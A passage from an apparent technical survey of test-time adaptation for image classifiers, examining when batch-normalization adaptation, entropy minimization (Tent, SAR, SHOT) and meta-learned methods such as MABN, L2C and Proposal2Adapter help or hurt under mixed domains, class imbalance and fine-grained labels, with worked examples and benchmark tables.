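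$$r_d = b_d - \sum_j w_j b_j$$

This is zero for every domain only if all the shifts are equal.

The two-class example from the discussion of label shift shows the effect on accuracy. The classes are equally common and center on −2 and +2, the boundary is at zero, and the classifier misclassifies 2.3% of images before any shift. The table gives the error in each of two domains of equal size.

| Shifts of the two domains | No adaptation | One correction for both | Separate corrections |
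|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and +3 | 2.3% and 42.1% | 15.4% and 15.4% | 2.3% and 2.3% |
| −3 and +3 | 42.1% and 42.1% | 42.1% and 42.1% | 2.3% and 2.3% |

When domains shift in opposite directions, the shifts cancel in the batch mean, so the correction doesn't move the values. The variance increases, but rescaling values around zero doesn't change any prediction. When only one domain has shifted, the shared correction lowers the average error from 22.2% to 15.4%, but makes the error on the unshifted domain much higher.

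### When only the proportions change

Adaptation can also do harm when the mix of images changes but the images themselves look the same. Burns and Steinhardt illustrate this with a single class, so class frequencies cannot change. In training, half the values for this class center on −9 and half on −1, each with variance 1. The two groups could be the same animal photographed by two cameras. The classifier is right when the value is below zero.

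At test time, the group at −9 supplies three quarters of the images. The overall variance is the variance within each group plus the spread between the groups, so the statistics change as follows:

$$\mu_s=-5,\quad \sigma_s^2 = 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 8^2 = 17$$

$$\mu_t=-7,\quad \sigma_t^2 = 1+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14\cdot 8^2 = 13$$

Matching the old mean and variance transforms each value into

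$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{\tfrac{17}{13}}\,(x+7)-5$$

This moves the larger group from −9 to about −7.3, where it is still safe. It moves the smaller group from −1 to about +1.9, across the boundary, and stretches its standard deviation to 1.14. The error for the class rises from

$$\tfrac14\,\Phi(-1)\approx 0.04 \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac14\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.86}{1.14}\right)\approx 0.24$$

The classifier now gets 95% of the smaller group wrong, up from 16%. Without adaptation, the change reduced the error for the class from 8% to 4%, because the easier group became more common.

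Burns and Steinhardt found a similar problem in a real network. Training on CIFAR-10 uses randomly cropped images with black padding, while the test images are uncropped. Normalization adaptation treats the missing padding as a shift, which lowered accuracy on the ordinary test images from 94.8% to 92.8%. Cropping the test images in the same way while computing the statistics restored accuracy to 94.8%. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, this cropping raised the adapted model's accuracy from 60.9% to 63.8%, slightly above the source model's 63.2%. But on ImageNet-C it lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3%.

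The assumption of one shared shift can fail even within a single image. When Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the edges of CIFAR-10 images, leaving a quarter of the area visible, normalization adaptation lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5%. The black border changed the average, so the correction distorted the visible part.

### Mixed styles on PACS

*DomainAdaptor* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on the photographs in PACS and adapted it to every combination of the other three styles. The table gives the accuracies in percent. The last column estimates the accuracy Tent would reach by adapting to each style separately. It is an average of the paper's single-style results, weighted by the number of images in each style.

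| Target styles | Source model | Tent | DomainAdaptor | Tent, each style separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 59.08 | 67.53 | 64.45 | 67.53 |
| Cartoon | 25.78 | 62.20 | 49.70 | 62.20 |
| Sketch | 29.84 | 43.70 | 50.79 | 43.70 |
| Art and cartoon | 41.45 | 48.18 | 56.64 | 64.69 |
| Art and sketch | 39.90 | 36.79 | 55.39 | 51.87 |
| Cartoon and sketch | 28.53 | 31.28 | 50.39 | 50.61 |
| All three | 35.96 | 36.33 | 53.88 | 54.78 |

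Tent helped when the model adapted to each style separately, but made the model worse when it adapted to art and sketches together. Adapting to all three styles together gained 0.4 points, while adapting to each separately would have gained almost 19.

It is less certain that mixed batch statistics caused this. DomainAdaptor, Zhang and colleagues' method, adapts to one batch and then resets the model. Its accuracy on each combination of styles is within 0.1 points of the weighted average of its single-style results. If its batches had mixed several styles, images in other styles would have altered the statistics, and such a close match would be very unlikely. More likely, each batch contained a single style and the styles alternated between batches.

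If Tent received the same batches, its statistics suited each one, and the damage came from carrying over scales and shifts learned on other styles. In that case, the damage may depend on how often the style changes. In 2024, Gui and colleagues presented the three styles one after another, and Tent with one step per batch still improved results on all three.

Keeping model updates from one batch to the next can reduce accuracy even within one domain. On Mini-DomainNet, a 126-class subset of DomainNet, Zhang and colleagues found that Tent lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 65.1% to 48.5% when it adapted online, keeping its updates between batches, but only to 64.4% when it reset the model after each batch.

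Better evidence about the statistics comes from 2025 experiments by Niu and colleagues, who adapted models to the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C both separately and mixed together. With batch normalization, accuracy was always lower on the mixed stream, for both Tent and test-time training. Networks with group or layer normalization, which don't use batch statistics, were less sensitive to mixing, and in some cases were about as accurate on the mixed stream. Shared statistics therefore appear to cause at least part of the loss on corrupted photographs.

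### Mixtures within a single domain

A single domain can itself mix several styles. Zhang and colleagues also ran leave-one-domain-out tests, in which normalization adaptation raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.0 point on PACS but lowered it by 1.2 points on Office-Home, 0.9 on Mini-DomainNet and 6.3 on VLCS. They suggest that images within a PACS domain share a style, while domains in the other datasets, such as Office-Home's art domain, contain several.

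Their measurements on PACS only partly support the idea. Sketches are very uniform and far from the source statistics, which should make them ideal for adaptation. A single Tent step with a reset, which does little more than replace the statistics, raised accuracy by 3.6 points on sketches and by 3.2 points on cartoons, even though individual cartoons differed much more from their batch and the batch was close to the source statistics.

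### Do single-domain batches help on WILDS?

If Rusak and colleagues were right about mixing, sorting the images by domain should bring back the gain.

The 2021 paper that introduced adaptive risk minimization (ARM), a way of training models to adapt, compared it with ordinary normalization adaptation, which needs no special training. The paper defines adaptation on batches from a single domain, and its WILDS experiments presumably used such batches too. The table shows the results for ordinary normalization adaptation, in percent. The source model's scores match those of Koh and colleagues.

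| Dataset and metric | Source model | Normalization adaptation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 88.6 | +18.3 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 | 20.0 | −9.9 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 53.0 | 51.6 | −1.4 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.2 | −2.1 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 71.6 | 46.4 | −25.2 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 13.8 | −17.2 |

The gain on Camelyon17 shows that the method worked as intended. It is close to the 18 points estimated earlier for an average source model.

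Accuracy on RxRx1 fell by almost ten points with experiments grouped, but by only 0.3 points when Rusak and colleagues mixed them. The two tests used different source models and implementations, so grouping may not explain the whole difference. Still, there is no sign that mixing had hidden a gain. Label shift is unlikely to have caused the drop, since class frequencies in RxRx1 are steady.

Training may explain this. The source model learned from batches that mixed experiments and cell types, so the features it relied on included differences between cell types. Using statistics from a single experiment removes those differences.

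ARM-BN, the batch normalization version of ARM, supports this explanation. At test time it works like ordinary normalization adaptation, but it also uses single-domain batches during training. It reached 31.2% on RxRx1, which is 11.2 points above ordinary adaptation and 1.3 points above the source model. Sypetkowski and colleagues also used single-experiment batches in both training and testing when they gained 12 points on the more detailed version of the dataset. For cell images, single-domain batches seem to help only when the model has also trained with them.

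The loss on FMoW was about as large as in the earlier test with mixed domains, but this test may not have removed all the mixing. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) counts only two test domains for FMoW, so it must define domains by year alone. A batch grouped this way still contains all five regions. Fully testing the explanation would require adapting to one region and year at a time.

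On iWildCam, normalization adaptation scored far below the 30.5 macro F1 it reached in the 2022 test described earlier. A likely reason is that each batch came from a single camera, and each camera records only a few species. Even ARM-BN, which trains on such batches, reached only 23.2. Both scores are lower than the source model's, so mixing cameras is a poor explanation for the failure on this dataset.

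Studies are hard to compare if they don't report how they formed their batches. According to WILDS's *Get started* guide, the standard evaluation loader reads test images without shuffling. The order of the files therefore determines whether a batch mixes domains. For example, the RxRx1 test set contains images from several experiments, but many of its batches could still have images from only one.

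### Uniform domains or balanced classes?

Sorting images by camera makes the images in each batch look more alike, but it can make the classes less balanced. Irie and colleagues found that certain domains correlate strongly with certain labels, mainly on iWildCam. Mixing cameras can partly cancel the differences in class balance.

Suppose there are two classes, and 7/8 of one camera's images show class A while 7/8 of another's show class B. Each camera also shifts the features by $b$ in the direction that moves its more frequent class toward the decision boundary. Both cameras supply the same number of images, so the two shifts cancel in the mixed mean, and so do the class imbalances.

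| Shift $b$ at each camera | Error with mixed cameras | Error with separate cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 27.0% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 27.0% |
| 1.5 | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 27.0% |

Separate correction removes the camera's shift but introduces a new error by treating the class imbalance as a shift. Here it lowers the error overall only if $b$ is greater than 1.5. With mixed cameras, the correction does nothing, so the mixed-camera column also gives the error without adaptation. For small shifts, not adapting the model is therefore as good as mixing and better than separate correction.

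Grouping also leaves fewer images for each correction. The WILDS test sets have enough images per camera or experiment on average, but a live stream is harder to group. If images from 48 equally active cameras arrive in random order, a batch of 64 contains only one or two from each. The system would have to collect about 3,000 images to get 64 from every camera, or keep separate running statistics for each one.

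Zhang and colleagues measured how adapting to small groups of images affects accuracy on PACS. With batches of four, normalization adaptation reached only 68.4%, compared with 79.4% for the source model. Groups of 64 gave usable statistics but left Tent little time to learn. Tent reached 80.8% when it restarted after every 64 images and 83.5% when it adapted online to a whole domain, so most of its gain depended on a long stream from one domain.

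### Methods for mixed streams

**Blending the statistics** limits the damage from an unsuitable batch. DomainAdaptor gives the stored source statistics a weight $\alpha$ and the batch statistics the remaining $1-\alpha$. It calculates the weight separately for each layer and batch:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_{st}}{d_t^i+d_s^i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the batch, and $d_{st}$ is the distance between the source and batch statistics. For image $i$, $d_t^i$ is the distance from its own statistics to those of the batch, and $d_s^i$ is the distance to those of the source. If all images have moved away from the source in the same direction, $d_{st}$ is large compared with each $d_t^i$, and the method mostly uses the batch statistics. If they have moved in opposite directions, the batch average stays near the source while the individual images lie far from both,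 so the method keeps most of the source statistics.

In the 2023 leave-one-domain-out tests, blending alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 4.0 points on PACS, 0.5 on Office-Home and 0.9 on Mini-DomainNet. Plain normalization adaptation had lowered accuracy on the last two, so blending prevents losses more reliably than it produces large gains. The best fixed weight for the source statistics was 0.7 on PACS and 0.8 on the other two, so they were still useful on all three.

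The weight on the source statistics also increased with layer depth in every PACS domain. The deeper layers are the most sensitive to class frequencies, so a similar weighting might suit camera-trap images.

Resetting the model after each batch stops it from carrying changes from one domain to the next. DomainAdaptor combines this with blending and a version of the entropy loss that learns more from images the model is confident about. It gained 17.9 points on the stream with all three PACS styles. But each batch probably had a single style, so this result doesn't show that DomainAdaptor can handle mixed batches.

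Methods that avoid batch statistics, such as group or layer normalization, remove the shared correction, but they also lose its benefit when the whole batch has shifted in the same way. On CIFAR10-C, Burns and Steinhardt found that networks with group normalization were initially more accurate than one with batch normalization, but the network with batch normalization was more accurate after normalization adaptation.

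Entropy minimization can still collapse in such networks. To prevent this, SAR not only skips very uncertain images but also uses a more cautious loss for the rest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho} E(x;\theta+\varepsilon)$$

$E$ is the entropy of the prediction for image $x$, $\theta$ is the set of parameters the method updates, and $\varepsilon$ is a small change to them of size at most $\rho$. The loss favors parameters at which a slightly wrong update does little harm. SAR also restores the original parameters if the average entropy falls too low, since a collapsed model is nearly always confident. In the 2025 experiments by Niu and colleagues, SAR needed this reset only three times and SAR² never needed it.

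## Do many or similar classes limit adaptation?

Adaptation has helped most on datasets with few classes, such as PACS and Camelyon17, and has helped less on Office-Home, DomainNet and RxRx1, which have many. One possible reason is that when there are many classes, a batch contains only some of them. Another is that datasets with many classes tend to include some that look alike.

Having many classes doesn't prevent gains, since adaptation works well on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000. Similar classes are a more plausible obstacle, at least for entropy minimization. But apparently no published test changes the labels while keeping the images and the model fixed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

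### How many classes a batch covers

If $K$ classes are equally common, a given class is missing from a batch of $n$ random images with probability $(1-1/K)^n$. The average number of classes in the batch is therefore

$$K\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The table applies this to batches of 64. The last column gives the average number of images needed for every class to appear at least once. Coverage is even lower when some classes are rare.

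| Dataset | Classes | Classes in a batch of 64 | Share of all classes | Images until every class has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 7.0 | 100% | 18 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 40.9 | 63% | 309 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 58.5 | 17% | 2,216 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 | 62.3 | 5% | 8,674 |

Batch statistics can still be accurate when a batch has few or no images of many classes, because the random error of a batch mean depends on the batch size and how much the images differ, not directly on the number of classes. The exception is a channel that responds to a single class. Suppose a channel averages 10 for birds and 0 for everything else, with a variance of 1 within each class. With 345 equally common classes, normalizing with the stored statistics turns a bird's value of 10 into 8.8. In a batch of 64 images with one bird, birds make up 1/64 of the images instead of 1/345. This raises the variance,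 so normalizing with the batch statistics gives 6.2. With seven classes and nine birds in the batch, both sets of statistics give about 2.4. A network trained on small batches has already been exposed to this effect, which may limit the harm.

Small or class-imbalanced batches also hurt adaptation when there are few classes. In 2022, *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* listed batches of eight as a case where adaptation on PACS becomes unreliable. Such a batch covers only five of the seven classes on average. When the images arrived sorted by class, accuracy fell to about 37%.

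T3A keeps the old template for any class that hasn't appeared yet. After one Office-Home batch, about 24 classes still have their old templates, even if every prediction is correct. The rebuilt templates contain whatever the new domain adds to all features, so a new image may match them better for reasons unrelated to its class. This bias should fade after a few hundred images. On a version of FMoW ordered by time, *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) found that methods that adapt only the classifier, like T3A, did better when batches had fewer classes, while methods that adapt the feature extractor did worse.

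**Losses that favor balanced predictions** have a different problem when there are more classes than images in a batch. The entropy and balance terms in SHOT's loss are then jointly lowest when every image is predicted to be a different class. But in an average Office-Home batch, about 23 of the 64 images repeat another image's class, so the loss favors wrong labels for them. The number falls to five or six on DomainNet and fewer than two on RxRx1, so the problem shrinks again when classes far outnumber images. It also can't be severe in practice, because SHOT was among the best methods on Office-Home.

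One remedy is to measure balance over many batches, as the DOT correction for label shift does. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, weight images in a similar way and estimate the share of class $k$ with a running average:

$$\hat{P}_t^{(k)} = 0.9\,\hat{P}_{t-1}^{(k)} + 0.1\,\frac{B_t^{(k)}}{B}$$

Here $B_t^{(k)}$ is the number of the $B$ images in batch $t$ that the model assigns to class $k$. The latest ten batches carry 65% of the weight. Ten batches of 64 images cover nearly all of Office-Home's classes and 84% of DomainNet's, but only 43% of RxRx1's.

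### Do gains shrink as the number of classes grows?

In their 2023 benchmark, Yu and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions to datasets with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, all in batches of 64. The table gives the source model's accuracy in percent and the changes in percentage points.

| | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Source model | 56.5 | 53.6 | 18.2 |
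| Normalization adaptation | +22.6 | +10.3 | +13.5 |
| Tent | +23.3 | +14.8 | +25.6 |
| T3A | +4.7 | −15.8 | −0.1 |

Normalization adaptation gained most with ten classes, but it gained more with 1,000 than with 100. Tent's learning step added a further 0.7 points with ten classes, 4.4 with 100 and 12.1 with 1,000, the opposite of the expected pattern if many classes made entropy minimization fail. However, the datasets differed in more than their number of classes. ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, also has five times as many images per corruption as the other two, which gives Tent more updates, and each dataset had its own network.

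Limited class coverage probably doesn't explain T3A's loss of accuracy on CIFAR100-C. All 100 classes should appear within the first 520 or so of the 10,000 images, and ten passes through the data raised T3A's accuracy only from 37.7% to 39.5%, still far below the source model's.

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) attributes the weaker results of normalization-based methods on CIFAR100-C to finer distinctions between classes. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of finer classes from the effect of a harder task. In the original 2020 experiments by Wang and colleagues, Tent's error was 3.0 percentage points lower than that of normalization adaptation with ten classes and 5.3 points lower with 100, but the relative reduction was larger with ten classes (17% against 12%).

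The natural-image datasets don't show a steady decline either. The next table adds VLCS and TerraIncognita to Iwasawa and Matsuo's 2021 leave-one-domain-out results for PACS and Office-Home. The network type and tuning rules are the same for every dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Source model | Normalization adaptation | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 5 | 74.3 | −3.0 | +1.1 | −12.7 | +1.7 |
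| PACS | 7 | 84.1 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | 45.8 | −3.5 | −3.2 | −11.2 | −1.2 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 66.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 |

Normalization adaptation and SHOT did worse on VLCS and TerraIncognita, which have five and ten classes, than on Office-Home, which has 65. A large number of classes therefore doesn't explain the poor results on VLCS and TerraIncognita.

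Comparing PACS with Office-Home or RxRx1 can't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because source accuracy and the type of shift also differ. Class frequencies differ too when the comparison involves the camera-trap datasets.

### How entropy minimization settles a near-tie

Similar classes create a difficulty that more images per class don't remove. Suppose a satellite image shows a hospital, and the model gives a probability of 0.50 to "office building", 0.48 to "hospital" and 0.02 to "lake". A step toward lower entropy changes the score $s_c$ of class $c$ in proportion to

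$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_c} = \sum_{j} p_c\,p_j\log\frac{p_c}{p_j}$$

Each term compares two classes and widens the gap between their scores. The table shows the result of applying ten steps of size 1 directly to the three scores, and the result when the first two starting probabilities are swapped.

| | Office building | Hospital | Lake | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
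| After ten steps | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Before, order reversed | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| After ten steps | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Entropy is the same whichever building the model predicts, so the loss can't show which is right. The outcome depends on a difference of 0.02, which slightly different lighting could reverse.

In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) derive a more general form of this equation for the image-and-text model CLIP. They studied methods that classify many random crops of an image and combine the most confident predictions. Over all images, a correctly classified crop had lower entropy than a misclassified one 79% of the time with one image encoder and 74% with another. But when the combined prediction was wrong even though at least one crop gave the right answer, both figures fell to 50%, no better than chance.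 Their results don't cover methods that adapt to whole batches, such as Tent.

A change in color is easier to correct because it moves all classes alike. Suppose office buildings center on −0.5 and hospitals on +0.5 along one feature, with a variance of 1 and a boundary at zero. The classifier misclassifies 31% of the images. If a new sensor adds 2 to every value, the error rises to 47%. Normalization adaptation can subtract the 2 without labels, which brings the error back to 31%. The error can't go lower because the two classes still overlap. Similar classes therefore limit the accuracy normalization adaptation can reach, but they don't stop it from correcting a shared shift. The 12-point gain on the original RxRx1 images is an example, since there were more than 1,000 treatments to tell apart, although that method also changed the training.

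### When other images help, and when they don't

Because Tent's parameters are shared across images, clearer images can influence how it classifies one whose top two classes score almost equally. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) found that entropy minimization pulls the features of test images into tighter clusters and moves those clusters apart. Entropy minimization worked almost as well on test sets consisting entirely of images the model had initially misclassified. If most images of hospitals form a cluster on the correct side of the boundary, an ambiguous one may move there with them.

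This fails if the shift has already merged the clusters of two classes. Nielen and colleagues argue that entropy minimization then tightens the merged cluster on one side of the boundary. They measured how often a ResNet-50 with group normalization output its most frequent prediction, before and after entropy minimization.

| Test images | Classes | Favored class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
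|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 2 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 2 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, moderate noise | 1,000 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | 1,000 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

With two classes and with 1,000, the model collapsed once and stayed stable once. In both collapses, the model was strongly biased before adaptation. Fog probably made many photographs look like geysers in one of them, but that similarity came from the shift rather than from finely divided labels.

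### Tests that change the labels

RLSbench provides the closest thing to a controlled test of label granularity in adaptation. It includes two tasks from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), which merged ImageNet classes into broader ones at different levels of the same hierarchy. Entity-13 has 13 broad classes such as "mammal", each made from 20 ImageNet classes. Entity-30 has 30 narrower ones such as "carnivore", each made from eight. In both tasks, the training and test images of a merged class come from different ImageNet classes.

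In Garg and colleagues' 2023 results, normalization adaptation lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 78.0% on Entity-13 and from 69.8% to 68.1% on Entity-30. Tent's results were almost identical. More than doubling the number of classes made the task harder but didn't increase the loss from adaptation. This is weak evidence because the two tasks use different selections of images and separately trained models, the scores average over artificial changes in class frequencies, and 30 classes are still few. Entity-13's broader classes also have a larger shift between training and test images, which could hide an effect of finer labels.

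*Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (2026) scores the same 546 car pictures by body type, make and model, but its adaptation uses labels. SAM 3, a general-purpose model, fell from a Cohen's kappa of 0.481 for body type to 0.063 for car model, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. SnapHead, which learns from 20 labeled images of each finest class, fell from 0.608 to 0.269. Its lead over SAM 3 grew from 0.13 to 0.21, so the finer classes still left plenty of room for improvement when true labels supplied the missing evidence.

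A similar design would work for test-time adaptation. Researchers could take one source model trained on FMoW's 62 land uses, give it the same batches, and add up the probabilities of similar classes before computing the entropy. In the example above, the merged class "building" would have a probability of 0.98, and the entropy loss would no longer push the two kinds of building apart. If Tent no longer lost accuracy when both versions were scored on the merged classes, similar labels would be the cause. The source model should stay the same. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found that training with fine labels can improve accuracy even on coarse classes, so a model retrained on merged labels would also have different features.

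### Recent tests on fine-grained recognition

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods on several kinds of shift. Tent raised CLIP's average accuracy by 0.5 points on ten datasets the paper groups as fine-grained and by 1.4 points on corrupted photographs. DeYO, a more selective form of entropy minimization, raised it by 0.6 points on the fine-grained datasets and 9.5 on the corrupted photographs. This fits the idea that these methods compensate for poor image quality better than they separate similar classes, but the two sets also differ in their images and in CLIP's starting accuracy.

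Methods that collect information across the stream did better on the fine-grained group. TDA stores confident examples of each class, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is from its earlier predictions. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent and the changes in points on six of the datasets. It also includes BATCLIP, which updates normalization layers, for comparison.

| Dataset | CLIP | BATCLIP | TDA | OnZeta |
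|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 88.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +3.6 |
| Car models | 65.5 | −0.6 | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| Flowers | 67.5 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.7 |
| Food | 85.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| Aircraft | 23.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +3.6 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 42.0 | −1.8 | +12.1 | +15.9 |

OnZeta improved accuracy on all six, so similar classes don't rule out gains without labels. But the averages overstate how well the methods separate such classes. EuroSAT accounts for almost half of TDA's 2.7-point average gain over the ten datasets, while the average gain on the first five in the table is about one point. CLIP also starts from class names instead of labeled training images, so some of these gains may come from correcting a poor match between a name and its pictures. A classifier trained on the same classes wouldn't make that error.

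## Do methods trained to adapt, or larger pretrained models, do better?

Methods trained to adapt and larger pretrained models both do better than adapting an ordinary model. On iWildCam, normalization adaptation and Tent brought no gain, but the best models trained to adapt have beaten ordinary training by four to seven points of macro F1. On PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the image-and-text model CLIP is more accurate without adaptation than older networks are with it.

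Adaptation accounts for only a small part of these improvements. It added at most five points in the ablations that come closest to isolating its effect. Most of the rest comes from pretraining and labeled images from the source domains.

### Rehearsing adaptation during training

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that adapting a model later, for example by lowering the entropy of its predictions, will make it more accurate. A developer with labeled data from many domains can practice this adaptation during training by treating each source domain in turn as new. The model adapts to a few images from that domain without using their labels, and the developer then checks on labeled images from the same domain whether the change helped. Adaptive risk minimization uses the same idea.

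*Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (2023) introduced a version called MABN, which adapts only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ of the normalization layers:

1. The whole network trains on labeled images from all source domains mixed together. It also learns a second task that needs no labels: predicting the features of one altered copy of an image from another copy.
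2. The other weights and the stored means and variances then stay fixed, and only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ continue to learn.
3. The procedure picks a source domain and draws a small unlabeled set $S$ and a separate labeled set $Q$ from it. One gradient step on the label-free task gives temporary values $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde\beta$.
4. The temporary model classifies the images in $Q$, and its loss there determines how the original $\gamma$ and $\beta$ change.
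5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat over many source domains.
6. In a new domain, the model takes the step on the label-free task once, using 12 unlabeled images on iWildCam and 32 on the other datasets. It then classifies every image from that domain.

Steps 3 and 4 are

$$(\tilde\gamma,\tilde\beta) = (\gamma,\beta)-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{self}}(S;\gamma,\beta)$$

$$(\gamma,\beta) \leftarrow (\gamma,\beta)-\delta\,\nabla_{(\gamma,\beta)} L_{\text{joint}}(Q;\tilde\gamma,\tilde\beta)$$

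where $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are learning rates, $L_{\text{self}}$ is the loss of the label-free task, and $L_{\text{joint}}$ adds a tenth of that loss to the classification loss. The second update favors starting values from which one unlabeled step improves classification.

The table gives the 2023 results in percent.

| Dataset and metric | Standard training | MABN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 38.3 | +7.3 |
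| iWildCam, accuracy | 71.6 | 78.4 | +6.8 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 92.4 | +22.1 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 | 32.7 | +2.8 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 36.6 | +4.3 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 53.0 | 53.2 | +0.2 |

The iWildCam result is the most impressive, because ordinary adaptation had failed there. On Camelyon17, normalization adaptation reaches 88% to 90% without special training, so MABN adds only a few points. The FMoW gain is also less impressive than it seems, since better-tuned standard training has reached 34.8% in the worst region, with a higher average than MABN.

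### How much comes from the adaptation step?

An ablation on iWildCam separates the training from the adaptation.

| Training | What adapts to each new camera | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 68.7 | 31.3 |
| With the label-free task | Nothing | 70.5 | 33.2 |
| With the label-free task | Whole normalization layer | 68.2 | 30.5 |
| With the label-free task | Scales and shifts | 71.1 | 33.9 |
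| Trained to adapt | Nothing | 74.7 | 36.8 |
| Trained to adapt | Scales and shifts, using another camera's images | 72.4 | 33.3 |
| Trained to adapt | Scales and shifts, using its own images | 78.4 | 38.3 |

Macro F1 rises by 7.0 points in total, and 5.5 of those come before the model has used any images from the new camera. Adaptation adds the other 1.5, not much more than the standard deviation of 1.2 between runs. It adds more to accuracy, 3.7 of the 9.7 points gained. Training over many simulated new domains evidently produces a better general model, even without adaptation.

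The special training still matters for the adaptation step. Without it, adapting the scales and shifts raised macro F1 by only 0.7 points. In a further test that varied the number of images, more images hardly helped a model without this training, and adaptation sometimes made it worse.

MABN also works with Tent if the stored statistics are kept. Running Tent on each batch after MABN raised macro F1 from 38.3 to 38.9. Recomputing the means and variances as well lowered the score to 31.9.

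### L2C and a missing baseline

Later methods start from CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of images and captions. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced L2C, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a smaller network beside it to supply information about the dataset that CLIP lacks. This network summarizes a new domain from 16 unlabeled images, and L2C uses the summary to adjust both the image features and the text features of the class names. Adaptation needs no gradient steps.

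L2C scored much higher than unadapted CLIP, but it had also learned from each dataset's labeled training images, which unadapted CLIP had not. With ViT-B/16, the smaller of the two CLIP vision transformers in these tests, L2C raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 9.7 to 35.2 and accuracy on Camelyon17 from 50.1% (chance level) to 94.2%.

| Version | DomainNet infographics, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-region accuracy |
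|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 48.2 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Trained on source domains, no domain-specific part | 51.7 | 33.2 | 36.0 |
| Domain-specific part added, ordinary training | 51.5 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Domain-specific part added, trained to adapt | 52.1 | 35.2 | 40.9 |

Source training without adaptation accounts for 23.5 of the 25.5 points on iWildCam and 21.5 of the 26.4 on FMoW. The domain-specific part doesn't help until the model also trains one domain at a time. The last row therefore combines two changes, and MABN shows that such training can also help an unadapted model. The final gains of 0.4, 2.0 and 4.9 points are best read as upper limits on what adaptation contributes.

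For ViT-B/16 on WILDS, Chi and colleagues compared L2C with unadapted CLIP and with L2C's predecessor, VDPG, which scored 30.1 on iWildCam. They did not compare L2C with ordinary fine-tuning, but *Proposal2Adapter* did in 2026. Its fine-tuned ViT-B/16 reached a macro F1 of 35.21, so L2C had no advantage over fine-tuning at this model size. Another group had reported 35.0 for the same kind of fine-tuning in 2023, so an unusually strong baseline can't explain the result.

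L2C beats FLYP on iWildCam with ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP model, scoring 48.6 to FLYP's 41.9. FLYP fine-tunes CLIP with its original image-and-text loss and doesn't adapt. On FMoW, L2C was 0.7 points better than FLYP in the worst region but 1.9 points worse on average.

### Proposal2Adapter

*Proposal2Adapter* trains a network that writes changes to CLIP's weights. CLIP's image encoder and the classifier built from the class names both stay fixed. For a new domain, the method works as follows:

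1. The unchanged encoder turns each of 16 unlabeled support images into a feature vector, and a small network compresses each vector into a code $c_i$ of 128 numbers.
2. For each weight matrix $W$ that the method adapts, further networks turn the code into two thin matrices, $U(c_i)$ and $V(c_i)$, whose product is a proposed change to $W$.
3. The method averages the $S$ proposals and adds the result to the old weights:

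$$M(c)=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,U(c)V(c)^{\top},\qquad \tilde W = W+\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}M(c_i)$$

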